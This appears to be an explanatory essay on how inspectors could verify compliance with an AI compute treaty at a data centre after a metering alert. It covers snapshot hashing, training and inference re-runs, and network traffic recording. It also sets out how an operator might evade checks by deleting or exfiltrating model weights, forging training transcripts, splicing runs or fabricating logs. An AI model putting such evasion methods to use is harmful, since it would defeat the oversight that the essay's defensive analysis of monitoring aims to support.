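Obstruction can be a misleading sign of how much a state is hiding, as it was in Iraq. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers were hiding real nuclear equipment at Fallujah, and until July 1995 Iraq denied ever having had an offensive biological weapons programme. But in the summer of 1991 it also secretly destroyed many of its undeclared missiles and chemical weapons. American-led investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq treated inspectors at site gates much the same way in 1997 as in 1991, although it had far less to hide.

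How strongly a delay suggests prohibited training depends on how much more often guilty states delay than innocent ones. Suppose the probability of prohibited training is 33% when the verifier makes a formal challenge, the minimum in the earlier example, and 90% of guilty states would delay. If 60% of innocent states would also delay, because their militaries share the data centres, a delay raises the probability only to 43%. If good arrangements for protecting secrets cut that 60% to 10%, a delay raises the probability to 82%. Agreeing on managed access in advance would therefore make delays rarer and make any that still happened much stronger evidence.

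Some kinds of delay are easier to justify than others. A military might have a good reason to keep foreigners out of one hall for a day while it covers its screens. It would be much harder to explain why it also needed to disconnect a power meter that had been running outside the building for two years.

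## What inspectors could still establish on site

Suppose inspectors enter the example site three weeks after a cadence alert, and the operator says a cooling pump had failed. If 700 accelerators began a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the day of the alert, the run ended four days before the inspectors arrived. What they can still learn depends on which evidence the operator could remove in that time.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | What it can show |
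|---|---|---|
| Running programs and working memory | Until the job ends or the power goes off | The code and model in use at that moment |
| Job logs, stored prompts, model files | Until someone deletes or edits them | What the operator ran, and when |
| Accelerators, cabling, network layout | Days or weeks of work to change | What the site is able to run |
| Staff knowledge, contractors' records | Months or years | What people saw, ordered and repaired |
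| The verifier's own sealed readings | As long as the verifier keeps them | When the site departed from its declared work |

The most informative evidence is the easiest to destroy. Inspectors who reached a running server could copy the model from its memory, but an operator can end a job in seconds. A stored model is almost as easy to remove. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses one terabyte as the size of a large model and 100 gigabits a second as a typical link speed at the edge of a data centre. At that speed, transferring the model off site would take 80 seconds.

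Hardware takes longer to change. If each rack holds 72 accelerators, as some current designs do, 700 accelerators fill about ten racks, and moving them means rewiring part of a hall. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the treaty's register and trace the cables. Baker and colleagues also suggest looking for hidden rooms, hidden power cables and unmetered generators, any of which could mean the meter had missed part of the site's demand. But a site may use the same accelerators and cables for inference one week and training the next.

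The operator cannot access the verifier's records. Two readings a second from the main supply take up almost no space, but a current probe like Kimpson's produces about 35 gigabytes a day, so the verifier might keep the probe's raw readings for a few weeks and only summary statistics after that. These records show when the anomaly occurred, so they are the best check on the operator's account.

### Checking the cooling story

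Inspectors should first check that the clocks agree. Suppose the operator says the pump stopped at 02:10 and the servers' power began to fall at 02:14. The building-management system, which controls the pumps and chillers and logs their condition, may run several minutes ahead of the verifier's meter. Inspectors can line up the two records using an event that appears in both, such as a voltage sag or a generator test.

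They can then use the coolant temperatures to estimate how hard the chips were working before the failure. The heat that water carries away is

$$P = \dot{m}\,c\,(T_{\text{out}} - T_{\text{in}})$$

where $\dot{m}$ is the flow in kilograms per second, $c$ is 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree, and the bracket is how much the water warms on its way through the halls. At 2,000 kilograms a second, 70 megawatts of heat warms the water by 8.4°C. If 70 megawatts is the accelerators' peak, the water would warm by about 4.2°C during inference and 7.5°C during training, at the average loads in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations. A week at 7.5°C before the pump failed would therefore be a reason to ask more questions, though heavy batch inference might explain it.

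Inspectors can also use throttling records to check whether the accelerators that slowed down were the ones the failed pump served. If accelerators on a healthy cooling loop slowed at the same moment, the pump failure does not fully explain the slowdown.

The broken pump is harder to fake than a log. Inspectors can look for a worn bearing or a burnt motor and ask the manufacturer about the serial number. As soon as the operator mentions the failure, the verifier should ask the operator to keep the pump for inspection. A repair invoice is most convincing when an outside contractor has a copy and the site's gate log shows the contractor's visit. An order for a new pump is much better evidence if the operator placed it before learning of the alert.

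Inspectors should interview staff separately. The technician on duty would know whether an alarm sounded at 02:10, and an engineer might know which jobs stopped. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read their employer's relevant declarations on a supervised computer, so they can point out anything that conflicts with what they know. Even honest accounts of a night three weeks earlier will differ by a few minutes. Staff may also fear their own government, and inspectors can do little to protect them after the visit.

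In three weeks, an operator could fabricate a consistent set of logs and use its own meter readings to make them roughly match what the verifier's meter recorded. A treaty could guard against this with hashes, which are short numbers calculated from files. Any change to a file produces a different hash. If the operator sent the verifier a hash of its building records every night, the verifier would learn nothing about their contents, but the operator could not rewrite them later without detection.

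Since even a genuine pump failure would not explain a cadence alert, the inspectors still have to find out what the accelerators were running.

### Shavit's snapshots

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a five-step scheme for accelerators to store evidence of the computations they run. The Chinchilla of the title is a language model.

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each accelerator saves a copy of the model parameters in its memory. The operator stores the copy. The accelerator stores its hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
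2. The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with its settings, its data in order and regular checkpoints of the whole model, and gives the verifier hashes of it.
3. Inspectors pick accelerators at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator produces the matching parameters and the transcript of the run they came from. A trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, repeats short segments of that run.
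5. If the transcript is genuine, the trusted cluster checks whether the run followed the treaty's rules.

To test a segment, the cluster starts from the checkpoint $W_i$, repeats the next $k$ training steps and compares its result, $W'_{i+k}$, with the operator's checkpoint:

$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert_2 < \varepsilon$$

The left side is the distance between the two sets of parameters. Rounding differs slightly each time, so this distance is rarely zero, and $\varepsilon$ allows for a little noise.

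The number of accelerators to inspect depends on how many the run used and for how long. For a single visit, Shavit's formula simplifies to

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\!\left(1 - q\,(1-e^{-ft})\right)}$$

where $p$ is the desired chance of finding a relevant snapshot, $q$ is the share of the site's accelerators in the run, $f$ is the number of snapshots per day and $t$ is the number of days the run continued after passing the treaty's limit. Snapshots from before that point do not incriminate anyone, so Shavit's calculation covers only runs that reach twice the limit. A verifier that wants to catch smaller runs can set its target at half the limit.

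To have a 90% chance of detecting a violation at the example site, inspectors would need to check about 280 accelerators if 700 of the site's accelerators had trained for 17 days past the limit, or about 140 if the whole site had done so for four hours. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 accelerators a year. At that rate, ten inspectors would need about ten days to check 280, much longer than the 84 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

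The scheme makes it much less of a problem if inspectors arrive late, because the hashes survive after the operator deletes the model. It would also suit an inference-only site particularly well. Inference does not change a model's parameters, so every snapshot should match a model the operator has declared.

Nobody seems to have built the whole scheme. Many existing accelerators lack the security features it needs. Shavit also had no reliable way for a chip to distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state.

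Researchers have made more progress with re-running training, though they have also found ways to cheat. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, note that people can forge records that pass the original test with less computation than honest training needs. In their version, the trainer must commit to hashes of its checkpoints before anyone draws the segments to repeat. If a share $x$ of the segments is fake, repeating $k$ segments exposes the forgery with probability at least $1-(1-x)^k$. If 5% are fake, repeating 45 gives a 90% chance of detection. In tests, the whole system wrongly rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, and the largest network had only 500,000 parameters.

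Checking random segments is a poor defence against splicing, in which a trainer joins parts of different runs, because the only false step is at the join. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the parameters.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, reached a more useful scale, with models of up to two billion parameters. Their software signs a record of every update during training and immediately repeats about 1% of updates. It made training take at most 1.19 times as long and caught nearly all substitutions of training data large enough to matter. But part of the software runs on the trainer's own machine, and they assume that the trainer cannot forge the software's behaviour. That may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, its intended use, but an intelligence agency would be much harder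 to guard against.

### Re-running declared work

The operator of the example site has declared only inference, so inspectors would mainly want to re-run a sample of that work. The operator records each prompt and answer, the model version and the random seed, which fixes the choices a chatbot otherwise makes by chance. It sends the verifier hashes of these records. Inspectors later choose some of the hashes at random, the operator supplies the matching records, and the trusted cluster runs the same prompts through the declared model.

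The recorded answers and those from a rerun may differ slightly even if the operator is honest, because computers can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use a statistical test to assess these differences. The verifier runs the declared model over the recorded prompt and answer, then tests whether the differences are small enough to be rounding noise or suggest a different model or setting. Rinberg and colleagues, in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), tested this approach on four open models with up to 30 billion parameters. They note that it flags software bugs as well as cheating, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate further.

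This is probably the most mature of the technical checks, and Baker and colleagues think operators could make inference exactly repeatable with fairly simple changes. Matching answers show that the declared model produced them, but not what else the accelerators did. The verifier also has to show that the declared work accounts for nearly all of the computing time, but an operator could inflate its declaration by, for example, counting the same job twice.

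By the time inspectors arrive, the operator may also have deleted its prompts without breaking any rule. Prompts can contain medical or military secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for perhaps only a few days. Inspectors who arrived after three weeks would then have nothing to re-run. The main obstacle to keeping prompts longer is privacy, since storage would add only about 0.01% to the cost of inference. The treaty could require operators to stop deleting records once the verifier raises an alert, though this would also warn a violator.

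### Recording network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would hash everything entering or leaving a data centre. It would sit on the cables between the site and the outside world and send only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter would give the operator a copy of that transmission to confirm that nothing else is leaking. The operator would store the traffic and have to produce any part the verifier later asks for. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 records at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

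The device could make it much harder to remove a trained model before inspectors arrive. It would not detect the training itself, because the accelerators exchange their gradients inside the building. Some information could still leave the site in the small rounding differences that re-running has to tolerate. Cankaya and colleagues put this leak at about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of a word). If all 70,000 accelerators at the example site produced 2,000 tokens a second, a one-terabyte model would take about a week to leave instead of 80 seconds. A three-week delay before inspectors arrived would still be long enough to remove it.

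Cankaya and colleagues have tested the design only as a software simulation. It handled about 39 megabits a second, or about 0.04% of the capacity of one 100-gigabit link. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Recorders inside the building would reveal more, but Baker and colleagues calculate that one could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep only random samples. Nobody yet has a complete method for working out from such samples what a cluster was running.

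### Protecting secrets during the visit

Negotiators could borrow some managed-access techniques from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a state cover sensitive equipment and have inspectors choose a random selection of buildings. The convention also lets the state log off its computers, which would be a bad rule for a data centre, where the computers hold the evidence.

Staff can easily shroud screens, labels and whole rows of racks, leaving visible only the equipment that inspectors have chosen. The inspectors should choose after they arrive, so that the operator cannot prepare the racks. If ten of the site's 972 racks hold the diverted accelerators, inspectors would have to open about 200 racks for a 90% chance of opening at least one of those ten.

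A random sample of 200 racks will almost certainly include some that the military wants to keep closed. The intelligence agency's 5,000 accelerators in the earlier example would fill about 70 racks, and roughly 14 would be in the sample. Excluding the agency's hall would leave enough unchecked hardware to finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run in less than a week. Shavit suggests moving the chosen servers to a neutral site after the owner removes their storage. This would keep foreigners out of the hall, but inspectors would lose everything in the servers' memory and on their drives, so it makes sense only if the accelerators have kept hashes of their own.

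Another option is to have a trusted computer cluster process the secret data and give the inspectors only a "yes" or "no". It could re-run the agency's image analysis and report whether the results matched, without showing anyone the images. In Baker and colleagues' design, the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the inspected state controls everything that leaves the room. A one-word answer can leak very little, whereas Baker and colleagues warn that a few kilobytes might be enough to reveal an algorithm. Because a "no" gives no reason, the two sides should agree in advance on how much more the cluster may then disclose.

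Accelerators with a sealed processing area that even their owner cannot read might eventually serve the same purpose without a separate cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that this technology still needs research before a treaty could rely on it, partly because current versions do not support jobs that span several accelerators. Cryptography might remove the need to trust the hardware. The protocol in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) lets an auditor choose a test after the developer has committed to a model, and certifies the result. Similar proofs for training are still slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model with only 10 million parameters.

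### What the inspectors could conclude

| Finding | Evidence needed | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Proof that training took place at the site, and that it was of a banned kind or above the limit | The treaty's penalties |
| Innocent cause | A confirmed cause that explains this type of alert, with declared work filling the computing time | The verifier closes the case and updates its list of known causes |
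| Undeclared but permitted work | Code and a partial re-run that identify the work, and enough computing time accounted for to rule out a banned run alongside it | A corrected declaration, and perhaps a penalty for the omission |
| Unresolved | None of the above | More checks, or a halt |

Inspectors could confirm a broken pump much more easily than a treaty violation. Finding a forbidden model on a drive would not be enough to establish a violation, because the operator might have trained it elsewhere or downloaded it. Inspectors would need to link the model to the site's accelerators, through a snapshot hash or a witness, and then show that the training run was large enough to break the rules. No site has Shavit's snapshots as of 2026, and without them inspectors would probably need the operator to have made a mistake or an employee to talk.

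Undeclared scientific work may be the easiest case to settle, because an honest operator has good reason to cooperate. The operator can show inspectors the code and rerun the job while the verifier's meter records. If the same line appears in the spectrum, the job could explain the alert. Baker and colleagues note that a trusted cluster can also repeat part of a physics simulation from saved checkpoints, much as it would repeat a segment of training.

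Baker and colleagues describe increasingly forceful responses to unresolved cases. The verifier can ask for clarification, examine more racks and staff at the suspected site, request more revealing outputs from the sealed equipment, or demand a temporary shutdown. States could also impose part of a penalty, so that nobody gains by committing many small violations that are each impossible to prove. The draft by Scher and colleagues would probably require a shutdown.

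### When inspectors find nothing

How much a fruitless inspection should reassure the verifier depends on how likely inspectors were to find evidence if there had been a violation. If $p$ is the probability of prohibited training before the visit and $d$ is the chance that inspectors would find proof of it, then

$$P(\text{training} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

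Suppose the probability of a violation starts at one-third, roughly the minimum for a formal challenge in the earlier example. If inspectors arrive within hours and would find proof of a real violation 90% of the time, an empty search lowers the probability to 5%. If they arrive after three weeks and would find proof 20% of the time, an empty search lowers it only to 29%. These detection rates are illustrative, since nobody has staged a mock violation at a data centre and sent inspectors in after different delays. Such an exercise would be fairly cheap and would show which records are worth protecting.

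A government could easily present a search that found nothing as proof that it complied with the treaty. The inspectors' report should therefore list which evidence still existed when they arrived and which was already gone. If the operator can document a broken pump but has no job logs from the week of the alert, the report should say that the pump failure is confirmed but the alert remains unresolved.
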